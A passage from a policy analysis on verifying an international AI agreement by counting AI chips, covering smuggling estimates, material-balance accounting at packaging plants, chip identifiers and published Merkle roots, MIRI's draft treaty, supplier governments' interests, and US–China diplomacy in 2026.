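Suppose the factories make 10 million H100-equivalents a year. If the agreement can tolerate only one hidden site with 10,000 of them, leakage must stay below 0.1%. If a looser limit on training runs lets it tolerate 100,000, leakage must stay below 1%. Epoch AI's median estimate of the amount smuggled is about 3% of the world's computing power, and its low estimate is about 1.4%, so the American controls have leaked more than either limit would allow.

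An agreement that only counted chips might lead to less smuggling, since buyers who can get chips legally have less reason to smuggle them. The remaining smuggling would come from governments that wanted chips nobody knew about, so the Soviet and Pakistani programmes are probably a better guide to it than the Chinese black market.

Secret smuggling by a government would also be harder to measure. Selling banned American chips is legal in China, so vendors advertise and talk to reporters, and researchers can estimate their sales. A government's secret purchases would produce no advertisements, and the first evidence might come from an informant several years after the chips disappeared.

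Inspectors would also have to examine the chips themselves. In the Super Micro case, the defendants allegedly moved serial-number labels onto the replicas. An inspector who only counted boxes and read labels could easily have accepted them. Switching on a sample of the servers and running a calculation on them would have exposed the replicas.

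## Counting chips from several inputs

A count that starts at the factories doesn't depend on catching smugglers. The verifier records what each plant receives and ships, and looks for a difference. Nuclear inspectors have long used this method, the material balance, to track uranium and plutonium:

unexplained remainder = opening stock + receipts − shipments − losses − closing stock

If the records are complete and accurate, the remainder is close to zero. A large remainder means somebody measured the material wrongly or removed some of it.

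### A balance for one plant

For AI chips, the work has five steps:

1. Each party declares its fabs, HBM plants, packaging plants and test sites, and the stocks of wafers, dies, memory and finished chips at each one.
2. Inspectors check the opening stocks, then measure what enters and leaves.
3. They convert each input into a number of chips.
4. They compare the results with one another and with the number of chips the plant declares.
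5. They investigate any gap too large for ordinary errors to explain.

For HBM, the conversion is:

chips = HBM stacks × packaging yield ÷ stacks per chip

Nvidia's B300 has eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, while Google's TPU v4 and Microsoft's Maia 100 have four, according to TechSearch International (2025). The number of packaged chips is wafers × packages per wafer × packaging yield.

A hypothetical packaging plant makes only chips like the B300 for three months. Each chip uses eight HBM stacks, two logic dies and one substrate, and each packaging wafer has room for 17 chips.

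| | HBM stacks | Logic dies | Packaging wafers | Substrates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 300,000 | 80,000 | 2,000 | 40,000 |
| Received | 4,200,000 | 1,050,000 | 31,000 | 520,000 |
| Closing stock | 420,000 | 110,000 | 3,000 | 50,000 |
| Used | 4,080,000 | 1,020,000 | 30,000 | 510,000 |
| Packages started | 510,000 | 510,000 | 510,000 | 510,000 |

All four inputs imply that the plant started 510,000 packages. If it declares a yield of 90% and had as many unfinished chips at the end as at the start, it should be able to account for 459,000 working chips and 51,000 failed ones.

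Agreement among these counts is hard to fake because the inputs come from different companies. To make 10,000 unrecorded chips, the plant would need 80,000 more stacks, 20,000 more dies, 10,000 more substrates and about 590 more wafers. If only the memory maker omitted its extra deliveries from its records, the recorded stacks would be enough for 510,000 packages, while the other inputs would be enough for 520,000. To hide the extra chips, every supplier would have to falsify its records by a matching amount.

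This protection is much weaker in a state that makes all the inputs itself. The government could order its companies to omit the inputs for the same 10,000 chips from their records, and the records would still agree. The verifier would then need at least one input that the state buys abroad or that inspectors measure themselves.

Even with honest suppliers, the plant can lie about its yield, because both conversions include it. Suppose that 95% of the packages work and the plant declares 90%. It makes 484,500 chips, declares 459,000 and hides 25,500, while all four inputs still point to 510,000 packages started. Inspectors can catch this only by examining the failures, since the plant claims 51,000 failed packages and has only half that many. The safeguards glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, similarly warns that operators can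 use unverified entries for waste and losses to adjust the remainder to whatever value they want.

### How accurate the count must be

Real balances rarely come to exactly zero, so inspectors must decide how large a remainder should raise an alarm. An expert group that advises the IAEA recommended a 90% to 95% chance of detecting a diversion, with false alarms less than 5% of the time. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014) explain in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* that each false alarm interrupts the plant, and that operators who get too many may ignore the alarms or switch them off.

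The two requirements together determine the smallest diversion that a balance can reliably detect. Let σ be the standard error of the remainder, which measures how far it typically strays from the truth. If the errors follow a bell curve, an honest plant's remainder exceeds 1.645σ only 5% of the time, so inspectors set the alarm there. A diversion of exactly 1.645σ would trigger it only half the time, because errors would lower the remainder as often as they raised it. To trigger the alarm 95% of the time, the diversion has to be larger by another 1.645σ:

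smallest reliably detectable diversion = 3.29 × σ

Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, gives the example of Japan's Rokkasho plant, designed to extract plutonium from 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. With a measurement error of 1% and one inventory a year, the smallest diversion inspectors could reliably detect is 246 kilograms of plutonium, enough for more than 30 bombs.

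Chip production is now large enough to create the same problem. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used about 377,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025, or about 59% of the supply, which implies a total of roughly 645,000. Suppose every wafer carried 17 packages the size of a B300 and 90% of them worked. The total would be about 9.9 million chips, and an error of 1% would be about 100,000 chips. The 3.29 rule gives these limits for a total of 10 million:

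| Standard error of the count | Smallest diversion detected 95% of the time |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6 million chips |
| 1% | 330,000 chips |
| 0.3% | 100,000 chips |
| 0.03% | 10,000 chips |

To notice 100,000 missing chips, the verifier must therefore know the total to within about 0.3%. To notice 10,000, enough to fill the smallest hidden site that satellites can reliably find, it needs a standard error of no more than about 3,000 chips in 10 million. The B300 is much more powerful than the H100, so fewer chips would fill such a site and the count would have to be even more precise.

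Estimates made from outside the factories are far less accurate than this. Epoch AI estimates Google's 2025 CoWoS use at 81,000 wafers, while JP Morgan estimates 96,000, perhaps because its figure includes some other companies' chips. At 15 working chips per wafer, the difference is about 230,000 chips. Epoch AI's figures for TSMC's 3 nm wafers are 4% to 13% higher than SemiAnalysis's, depending on the quarter.

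Yield is even more uncertain. In its cost estimate for Nvidia's B200, Epoch AI assumes that between 65% and 95% of packages work. Over that range, the total in the example would vary from 7.1 million to 10.4 million chips. The total also depends on the mix of models. If a fifth of the wafers had carried H100-sized packages, at 28 per wafer, the plants would have made 13% more chips.

The estimate also depends on the dates chosen. Epoch AI's shorter summary puts the 2025 supply at 580,000 to 625,000 wafers because it shifts the year back by eight weeks to match when factories packaged the chips. In its FAQ, Epoch AI says it is more confident in its annual figures than its quarterly ones, and notes that several outside estimates are close to them. Such figures can reveal a rush to stockpile millions of HBM stacks, as they did in late 2024, but they cannot show that 10,000 chips are missing.

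More frequent balances would help with only some kinds of error. In a weekly balance, about 192,000 chips would pass through between inventories, and a 1% error would be about 1,900 chips. Inspectors could then reliably detect a sudden loss of about 6,300 chips, but a plant could divert 200 a week and have 10,000 within a year. Inspectors could look for such a slow diversion by adding up the weekly results, because random errors partly cancel out. After 52 weeks, the standard error of the total would be about 14,000 chips, and the smallest reliably detectable diversion would be about 46,000.

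Systematic errors, such as a wrong figure for yield or packages per wafer, would not cancel out because they push every measurement in the same direction. Weekly checks would also raise false alarms two or three times a year at every honest plant.

Explaining an alarm can take years. Lyman describes a Japanese plutonium fuel plant at Tokai, where the amount of plutonium unaccounted for had grown to about 69 kilograms by 1994. Powder had stuck inside the equipment, but the operator resisted cutting the equipment open so that inspectors could measure the powder. After the dispute became public, the operator spent two years and $100 million bringing the unexplained amount below 10 kilograms. At Britain's Thorp plant, a leak of solution containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium went unnoticed for eight months until accounting staff found a discrepancy in March 2005. Either delay could give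 a hidden site time to finish a forbidden training run.

### Counting chips one by one

Plutonium is hard to account for because it moves through a plant as liquid and powder, so inspectors have to estimate the amount from samples. The IAEA applies its statistical test of unaccounted-for material only to plants that handle loose material. Where material stays in separate items, inspectors can count them, and even one missing item needs an explanation. AI chips are separate items, so a packaging plant could keep a list of every chip.

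The list could still be false, but inspectors can check it by taking a random sample. The IAEA's formula for the size of the sample is:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

where N is the number of items on the list, D is the number of false ones that inspectors want to be able to catch, and β is the chance of missing all of them. If 10,000 of 10 million listed chips are missing or fake, inspectors need to examine only about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If 100,000 are false, they need about 300.

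The formula holds only if inspectors choose the chips at random, can reach any chip they choose and can recognise a fake. If the sample is a few thousand chips, they can switch on each one and run a calculation. But sampling from the list cannot reveal chips that the plant never listed.

To match a chip to the list, inspectors need an identifier that nobody can transfer to another chip. Naci Cankaya's *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* describes one. While a die is still on the wafer, the fab can blow microscopic fuses in it to record its production lot, wafer number and position on the wafer. Inspectors can read this code through test pins on the circuit board without opening the package.

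Nobody can restore a blown fuse electrically. A cheater could blow more fuses and spoil the code, but they would have to open the package and rebuild part of the circuit with an ion beam to write a number of their choice. A laboratory could probably find signs of that work.

These codes would also help inspectors detect false yield reports. A wafer has a fixed number of positions, so the fab can record whether it sold, stored or scrapped the die from each one. If a fab sold dies that it had listed as scrap, inspectors who found one in a working chip would have proof that the record was false.

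### A fingerprint of TSMC's records

The codes are useful only if the records behind them are accurate. Cankaya points out that in August 2025 Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, on suspicion of stealing secrets about the company's 2 nm process. Investigators found that the suspects had taken more than 1,000 photographs of TSMC screens. An insider with such access might also be able to delete the records of smuggled chips.

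Cankaya therefore proposes that TSMC publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its chip records as soon as possible. A hash function turns any record into a short string of characters, and changing one digit of the record produces a completely different string. TSMC would hash the record of each chip, combine the hashes in pairs, hash each pair, and repeat until a single hash remained. Cryptographers call this structure a Merkle tree and the last hash its root. TSMC would publish only the root, with a new one for each batch of chips.

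If anyone later changed or deleted a record, the root calculated from the archive would no longer match the published one. TSMC could also prove that a particular chip was in the archive without revealing the others, by showing inspectors that chip's record and the hashes needed to recalculate the root. For an archive of 10 million chips, inspectors would need only 24 hashes. Web browsers already rely on the same structure to check the certificates that websites use to prove their identity.

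The proposal has several limits:

- **Existing records.** Cankaya infers from industry practice, not from any TSMC statement, that TSMC has kept a complete archive.
- **Honesty at the start.** The root can show that nobody has changed the records since TSMC published it, but not that they were true at the time. Cankaya thinks early falsification is unlikely, because TSMC would have had to make secret chips before governments had much reason to want them. That argument is good for chips made before anyone expected an agreement, but weaker for later batches.
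- **Number and location.** TSMC would not disclose how many chips each root covers or where they went. Inspectors would need access to the archive for the count, and to the buyers' records for the locations. Cankaya cites a 2019 method by Zhang and Guin in which each company signs the chip's code when it passes the chip on.
- **Other factories.** A TSMC archive would not cover dies from SMIC or Samsung.
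- **Copied codes.** A fake chip could return a real chip's number, because the number is not secret.

A secret key inside each chip would be harder to copy than a number, but Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. SEMI's *Stopping Counterfeits with Physics* describes another option, identifying a chip by the tiny, random variations that manufacturing leaves in it. Nobody can deliberately reproduce these variations, but somebody would have to measure them in every chip at the factory and keep the results.

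### Inspectors at the gate

A plant could keep perfect records of most of its chips and secretly ship out the rest. Arms control inspectors dealt with a similar problem by watching the exits of missile plants. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of American and Soviet missiles. The treaty let each side post up to 30 inspectors around the clock at one former missile plant in the other's territory, according to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. American inspectors watched a plant at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors watched one in Magna, Utah. The arrangement lasted until 31 May 2001.

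Votkinsk still made long-range missiles that the treaty allowed, so the inspectors had to check that no banned missiles left the plant among them. They were to do this with CargoScan, an American X-ray machine large enough to scan a railcar. *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile*, in The Moscow Times, describes a crisis in March 1990, when the two sides disagreed about whether the machine was ready and a missile left the plant anyway.

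The later START treaty, which limited long-range weapons, specified the equipment that inspectors could install. The U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty Annex 9 to the Inspection Protocol* lists infrared beams, road sensors, gates, measuring rods and perimeter fence sensors. Much of this equipment is for checking vehicles and large objects.

Unlike a missile, which needs a railcar, an AI chip fits in a hand, and an HBM stack is even smaller. Inspectors at a packaging plant would therefore have to search people, parcels and waste as well as lorries. X-rays would still help them recognise AI chips.

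Inspectors could also put seals on stores of HBM and cameras over the packaging lines, as they do in parts of nuclear plants. Companies may object that cameras could reveal trade secrets. Kuperman and colleagues describe how Brazil hid large parts of its Resende uranium enrichment plant behind walls and coverings when inspectors came in 2004, though it reached an agreement with the IAEA later that year. Chipmakers would probably accept inspectors at the gate more readily than cameras, since the inspectors would see only what leaves the plant.

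### How the count can fail

The methods of cheating leave different traces, and some leave none in the records of the declared plants.

| Method | Effect on the count | How inspectors could find it |
|---|---|---|
| False yield | Inputs agree, but the plant declares too few working chips | Count failed packages; compare testers' logs; look for "scrapped" codes in working chips |
| Undeclared stock | Declared plants make more than their deliveries allow; hidden plants leave no trace | Compare suppliers' old sales with the chips made since |
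| Changed design | Inputs imply different numbers of packages | X-ray or open a sample |
| Altered records | Archive no longer matches the published root | Recalculate the root; compare with customers' records |
| Fake chips | Total is right, but some chips don't work or have copied codes | Run calculations on a random sample |
| Undeclared plant | Suppliers ship more than declared plants receive, unless the suppliers are secret too | Trace dies, HBM and machines; interview staff |

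Undeclared stock is a particular problem at the start of an agreement because every later balance depends on the opening figure. Samsung's records could confirm how many HBM stacks Chinese companies bought before the American ban, but inspectors would still have to work out how many the companies had used. If the companies had made 1 million working chips with eight stacks each, they would have used 11.4 million stacks at a packaging yield of 70%, or 10.7 million at 75%. The difference is enough for about 95,000 more chips before packaging losses, so inspectors would need to examine the stock and the old production records.

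Changing a chip's design usually changes the ratio between its inputs. Suppose a plant takes the parts for 10,000 chips with two logic dies and eight stacks each, and instead builds 20,000 chips with one die and four stacks each. The die and stack records would still match the declared design, but the plant would need 10,000 extra substrates.

Some changes to a chip don't affect any of the quantities being counted. For example, a cheater might alter a die so that it returns a false identity code or appears less powerful than it is. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a paper from Oxford (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026), surveys possible attacks from design through manufacturing and concludes that no single countermeasure is sufficient. It recommends several layers of checks, with the strictest for the chips whose compromise would do the most harm. It also suggests neutral verification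 bodies and ways to share data while protecting companies' secrets. Publishing the root of TSMC's archive would be a simple example of such sharing.

Ordinary tests of whether a chip works offer almost no protection against alterations that don't affect its normal behaviour, according to *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026). Detailed X-ray scans and stripping a chip layer by layer give much stronger evidence, but they are too slow and expensive to use on every chip. The paper proposes a quicker check based on how much power the chip draws. For a count, inspectors could reserve the slow methods for the random sample of about 3,000 chips, or for a smaller group that looked suspicious.

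Inspectors could also make alterations harder. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses how to produce security processors that every party would trust to enforce an agreement on AI chips. It suggests locking factory machines to one approved design unless an international official permits a change, and having someone other than the manufacturer test the finished processors. A cheater would then have to alter several machines without the overseers noticing, interfere with the random selection of samples, and avoid detection by detailed scans. The same precautions would suit the part of an AI chip that holds its identity code.

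An undeclared plant is the hardest kind of failure to find. If it buys dies or HBM from declared suppliers, those suppliers will have shipped more than the declared plants received. If its suppliers are secret too, no declared record will include its chips. Fabs are currently too large to build in secret, and Koopmanschap and Barten would halt production at any fab where the verifier could not track it. Barnett and colleagues suggest using satellite images and electricity use to confirm that a closed fab stays closed.

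Neither approach would work as well for a small packaging line. But the line would need trained workers, and Scher and Thiergart think interviews and whistleblower programmes are likely to be effective ways to check claims about chip production.

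## Writing the count into an agreement

Inspectors can count chips only where a government lets them in. An agreement has to list the plants, give inspectors rights there, and set out what happens when the counts don't match. The fullest attempt so far is Article VI of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, published in November 2025. MIRI wants to ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations until researchers know how to build superintelligent AI safely.

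### Article VI

Under the agreement, a technical body would organise inspections, and an Executive Council would supervise it. The Council would at first include only the United States and China, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions.

Monitoring would start when a fab begins making logic dies or HBM and continue through testing, packaging and server assembly. It would also cover key inputs, such as EUV machines. Inspectors would follow each new AI chip until its owner installed it in a declared data centre. If inspectors could not monitor a plant, the plant would have to stop making AI chips until the technical body accepted its arrangements. If monitoring failed everywhere, MIRI's fallback is to ban new AI chips, though inspectors would still have to confirm that fabs were not making them.

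Article VI would normally let members sell AI chips to one another as long as the technical body tracked the sales, but would bar sales to non-members. Sales of chipmaking equipment, even between members, would need approval from both the United States and China, because a factory can keep producing chips long after its owner leaves the agreement. The Council could cap each year's output to keep states from building up large stocks before withdrawing. A state that withdrew would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. MIRI acknowledges that this would be hard to enforce, since sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after the country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

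MIRI cites two precedents for inspecting plants. Under the INF missile treaty, inspectors could weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles leaving a factory, and the IAEA advises builders on making nuclear plants easy to inspect. For the trade rules, MIRI cites the NPT, the Chemical Weapons Convention, CoCom, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and American chip controls. The INF treaty is an imperfect model because the two rivals inspected each other's plants, whereas much of the chip counting would happen in countries on neither side.

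MIRI leaves the list of plants, the inspection methods and the exact definition of an AI chip to annexes that negotiators would have to write. Its working definition depends partly on what a chip's designer intended, so it has the same weakness as the "dominant function" test that smugglers of HBM reportedly exploit. Its limit on unmonitored clusters is more precise. A cluster needs monitoring if it has more computing power or more memory than 16 H100s, which have 1,280 gigabytes in total. Five Nvidia B300s would exceed the memory limit.

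Another useful rule, in Article V on data centres, requires owners to treat broken or defective chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction. If the annexes applied this rule to packaging plants, it would also help to prevent false yield reports.

### How other proposals treat production

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a hypothetical system that starts further up the supply chain. Makers of chipmaking machines would report their output, and inspectors would monitor purchases and perhaps watch the gates of the few dominant suppliers. At fabs, inspectors would look for undeclared machines and compare the building with its plans. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) likewise proposes fab inspections to determine how many chips a plant makes and what kind.

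Later proposals disagree about how much should depend on tracking chips.

| Proposal | Tracking of new chips | Violations it aims to catch |
|---|---|---|
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | Every chip, from fabrication to a declared data centre | Unmonitored clusters above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Scher and Thiergart | From the fab, with a registry of owners and sample inspections; later, chips that report their own location | Large training runs, including runs split between sites of about 5,000 chips |
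| Baker and colleagues | Random samples, from manufacture to destruction | Thousands of chips used for months |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chip tracking as one of several overlapping ways to find hidden computing power. Inspectors would check the location and owner of randomly chosen chips, and small owners might be exempt. Baker and colleagues see searches for hidden data centres as only a supplement, because a state can disguise a site or spread a training run over many small ones. They put more weight on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies.

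The choice of target determines how exact the count must be. No material balance could detect 16 missing chips among 10 million, so enforcing MIRI's limit would depend on registered owners, sales records and informants. A count that can detect 10,000 missing chips would come much closer to what Baker and colleagues need.

### Who would have to agree

Six governments control most of the plants and inputs that a count would use. The gains and risks below are inferences from their commercial and political positions, because none has formally responded to a proposal like Article VI.

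| Government | What inspectors would need | Possible gain | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | TSMC's fabs and packaging plants | Secure sales to all members | Beijing learns about TSMC's production |
| South Korea | SK Hynix's and Samsung's HBM records and plants | Legal HBM sales to China | A Chinese competitor benefits from the data |
| Japan | Records of resist, substrate materials, testers and tools | Fewer demands to join new bans | Chinese retaliation if it helps to enforce the agreement |
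| Netherlands | ASML's sales and service records | Continued business in China | Losing control over its own export decisions |
| United States | Micron's, Intel's and other plants on its soil | Inspectors inside Chinese plants | Giving up part of its lead in chips |
| China | SMIC, CXMT, SJ Semiconductor and Huawei's suppliers | Legal access to HBM and better chips | Exposing its industry and remaining behind |

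Taiwan is the most awkward case because it makes most of the world's AI chips but could not easily sign a treaty with China. MIRI proposes copying Taiwan's existing nuclear arrangement. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT but considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and the IAEA inspects its nuclear plants under an agreement that also includes the United States.

The arrangement would solve the problem of Taiwan's legal status but not the problem of trust. Under MIRI's draft, the technical body would pass everything it learned, including data on TSMC's output, to both Washington and Beijing. The veto is also a danger. If monitoring at a TSMC plant broke down, the plant would need the technical body's approval to reopen, which China could apparently block. The United States could do the same to SMIC.

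The veto over chipmaking equipment would affect Japan and the Netherlands most. Washington could stop ASML from selling a machine to China, much as it tries to now, but Beijing could also stop ASML from selling one to TSMC. MIRI's proposal would let the Council admit states with particular leverage over AI, and all four supplier governments would qualify, but more members would mean more vetoes. A simpler change would be to give each supplier government a vote only on decisions about its own plants and exports.

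China would have reason to worry about being locked into second place. Besides the rule on equipment, Article VIII restricts research that improves the manufacture of AI chips or their components. Applied strictly, it could stop CXMT from improving its low HBM yield. It would also hold back TSMC and SK Hynix, but they would start from a much stronger position.

### Inspectors inside China

Foreign suppliers' records could cover most of the world's AI chips, but they would miss chips that China makes entirely at home. MIRI acknowledges China's emerging supply chain but still considers monitoring current production quite feasible. It is feasible only if China admits inspectors.

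Huawei's expected 2026 output could fill 88 hidden sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents each. Inspectors posted only at memory plants would miss the many Huawei chips that have no HBM. Inspectors would also need to count the good dies leaving SMIC's 7 nm lines and compare that number with the dies arriving at packaging plants.

These inspectors would also have to make their own measurements, since the government could falsify all the companies' records together. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing the IAEA's practice of checking a nuclear plant against its plans during construction to make sure it has no hidden rooms or pipes. This would suit the new plants that Chinese chipmakers are building. Older plants would need a more thorough search.

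China would probably ask for equal access to American plants, as the Soviet Union did when its inspectors went to Utah. Washington would be hard to persuade, because it has spent years trying to keep chipmaking knowledge out of China. Posting Chinese inspectors at the factory gates, where they could count and scan what leaves, would reveal less than admitting them to the production lines.

### Does denial make verification easier?

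Scher and Thiergart argue that export controls make verification easier by concentrating AI chips in fewer countries, which reduces the number of governments whose cooperation a verifier needs. They suggest that controls on chipmaking equipment would similarly concentrate chip factories. They also think an international agreement might be unnecessary, at least in the short term, if controls and strong cybersecurity preserved a large American lead.

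The best evidence for this view is that China makes little computing power. Huawei's 2026 output is expected to be less than 4% of Nvidia's. A verifier with access to TSMC, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron could therefore see nearly all of the world's new AI computing power.

The opposing argument is that denial pushes the target to build a second supply chain that no foreign inspector can enter. The growth of Chinese toolmakers and Huawei's move from TSMC to SMIC support this argument. Denial also created a black market for AI chips. If China had bought those chips openly, Nvidia would at least have known how many there were. As a middle course, Baker and colleagues propose replacing some of the blanket bans with a system in which countries could buy advanced chips if others could verify how they used them.

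It is also hard to threaten a state with the loss of something it can't buy. A government that has already banned HBM sales can only offer to lift the ban. That offer is valuable while smuggled memory is so expensive, but it will lose value as CXMT improves.

Whether denial helps or hurts an agreement depends largely on how many hidden chips the agreement can tolerate. Denial has worked well at limiting China's total computing power, which matters most if only the very largest training runs are dangerous. But by Epoch AI's estimates, one year of Huawei's output and the smuggled chips together could fill about 150 sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents each. An agreement with a low limit on training would have to account for all of these chips, and denial has made that harder.

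China also develops substitutes for machines it can still buy, so the evidence does not show that it would have stayed dependent without controls. Lifting the bans unconditionally would therefore be a poor trade. It would be better to supply legal HBM in instalments in return for inspectors at named Chinese fabs, memory plants and packaging plants.

### China's chokepoints

China can also put pressure on the countries that supply it. In October 2025 it announced its widest rare-earth controls yet. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) reports that the controls added five elements to the control list and, for the first time, covered goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths. This foreign reach resembles that of the American foreign direct product rule. The Chinese rules also called for case-by-case review of exports for making logic chips at 14 nm or below.

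Beijing suspended the October rules for a year after trade talks with Washington. On 9 November 2026, a day before the suspension was due to end, Beijing extended it by only two months (AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026)). The extension also covers industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology (Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026)). Separate rules from April 2025 still require licences for seven other rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium.

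A third set of rules covers gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms makers use. China generally banned their export to the United States in 2024 and suspended the ban in November 2025. It has extended the suspension to 27 January 2027 but still bars sales to American military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

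These materials would be of little use for counting AI chips, because most of them go into magnets, power electronics, optical equipment and weapons. They matter because China can withhold them in retaliation, as the 2025 dispute over chip design software showed. If suppliers stopped HBM deliveries after a failed count, Beijing could respond by withholding magnets from carmakers in Japan, Europe and the United States. The gallium ban applied only to the United States, but the October rules could affect Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, where most AI chips and memory come from.

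An agreement could reduce this risk by separating its deliveries from ordinary trade disputes. Members would promise to withhold listed inputs, including rare earths, only in response to a violation. The two-month extensions suggest that neither government is ready to make that promise.

### When the count falls short

Compliant plants sometimes have unexplained remainders, so the first response to a shortfall should be mild. The following sequence combines MIRI's procedures with the checks available at packaging plants.

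| Finding | Response | Time to take effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder above the alarm level | Recount stocks, examine failed packages and compare tester logs | Days to weeks | Some alarms will be false |
| Plant cannot explain the gap or refuses access | Seal stocks, hold finished chips and stop production | At once, if inspectors are on site | The government could expel the inspectors |
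| Evidence of a hidden site | Inspect the site at short notice | Within 24 hours of approval | Needs both American and Chinese consent |
| Confirmed diversion | Suspend deliveries of chips, HBM, resist and parts | Weeks to years | The state can use its stocks |
| State keeps the hidden chips | Demand their surrender, impose wider sanctions and, as a last resort, use force | Uncertain | Could lead to war |

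A refusal to admit inspectors is easier to deal with if the agreement defines it as a violation. Baker and colleagues point out that states could presume that a party blocking inspectors has something to hide, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. Other members could then respond without first proving that chips were missing.

MIRI's draft lets a government raise a concern and expect an explanation within five days, but inspecting a suspected site requires consensus in the Council. This is a serious gap, because China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which MIRI used as a model, a requested inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council votes against it.

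An agreement could suspend deliveries without a vote. It could extend the principle of the American licence exception for older HBM to every packaging plant, so that each plant received its next delivery only after the count for the last one balanced.

A suspension would probably come too late to stop a determined violator. The hypothetical packaging plant in the previous section ended the quarter with 420,000 HBM stacks, or about nine days' supply. At eight stacks per chip and a yield of 90%, that is enough for 47,000 working chips. The plant would also have about eight weeks' worth of unfinished chips, enough for about 280,000 more. If its government expelled the inspectors on the day deliveries stopped, it could still finish about 330,000 chips.

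Even if each chip were only as powerful as an H100 and ran at 40% of peak speed, 330,000 of them could perform 10²⁷ operations in about three months. A violator with only 10,000 hidden chips would pass MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about three days, which is less than the five days allowed for an explanation.

Cutting off other inputs would take even longer to have an effect, perhaps months for advanced resist and years for machine servicing or quartz. Smaller stocks of HBM would help a little, but a plant will always have unfinished chips on its lines.

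A cut-off would still help deter violations, since a state that lost deliveries would struggle to expand or replace its chips in later years. It would work best against a slow violator that needed several more years of production. To stop a fast one, inspectors would have to seal the stocks and finished chips before they left the plant. A government that expelled the inspectors would at least reveal its intentions, and satellites could find a site with 330,000 chips because it would need hundreds of megawatts of power.

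### Diplomacy in December 2026

No government has proposed an international count of AI chips, and MIRI wrote in 2025 that the political will for its proposed treaty did not yet exist. In September 2026, however, the presidents of the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third summit of the year. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish basic safeguards for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*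 (2026)).

The summit did not settle the disputes over AI chips and export controls, as Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Washington's new restrictions on remote access to AI chips took effect the same day. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. An inspection system like MIRI's would need much more than either leader has offered. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who expect the new chip controls and an unfinished tariff deal to test the truce. The leaders plan to meet again at a G20 summit, according to The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026).

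Britain, which takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, hopes to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

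The UK's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. None of the four aims mentions chips. Independent checks come closest to verification, but they would send experts into AI companies, not chip factories. The Greek news site Enikos, summarising a Politico report, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable among the obstacles to the compact.
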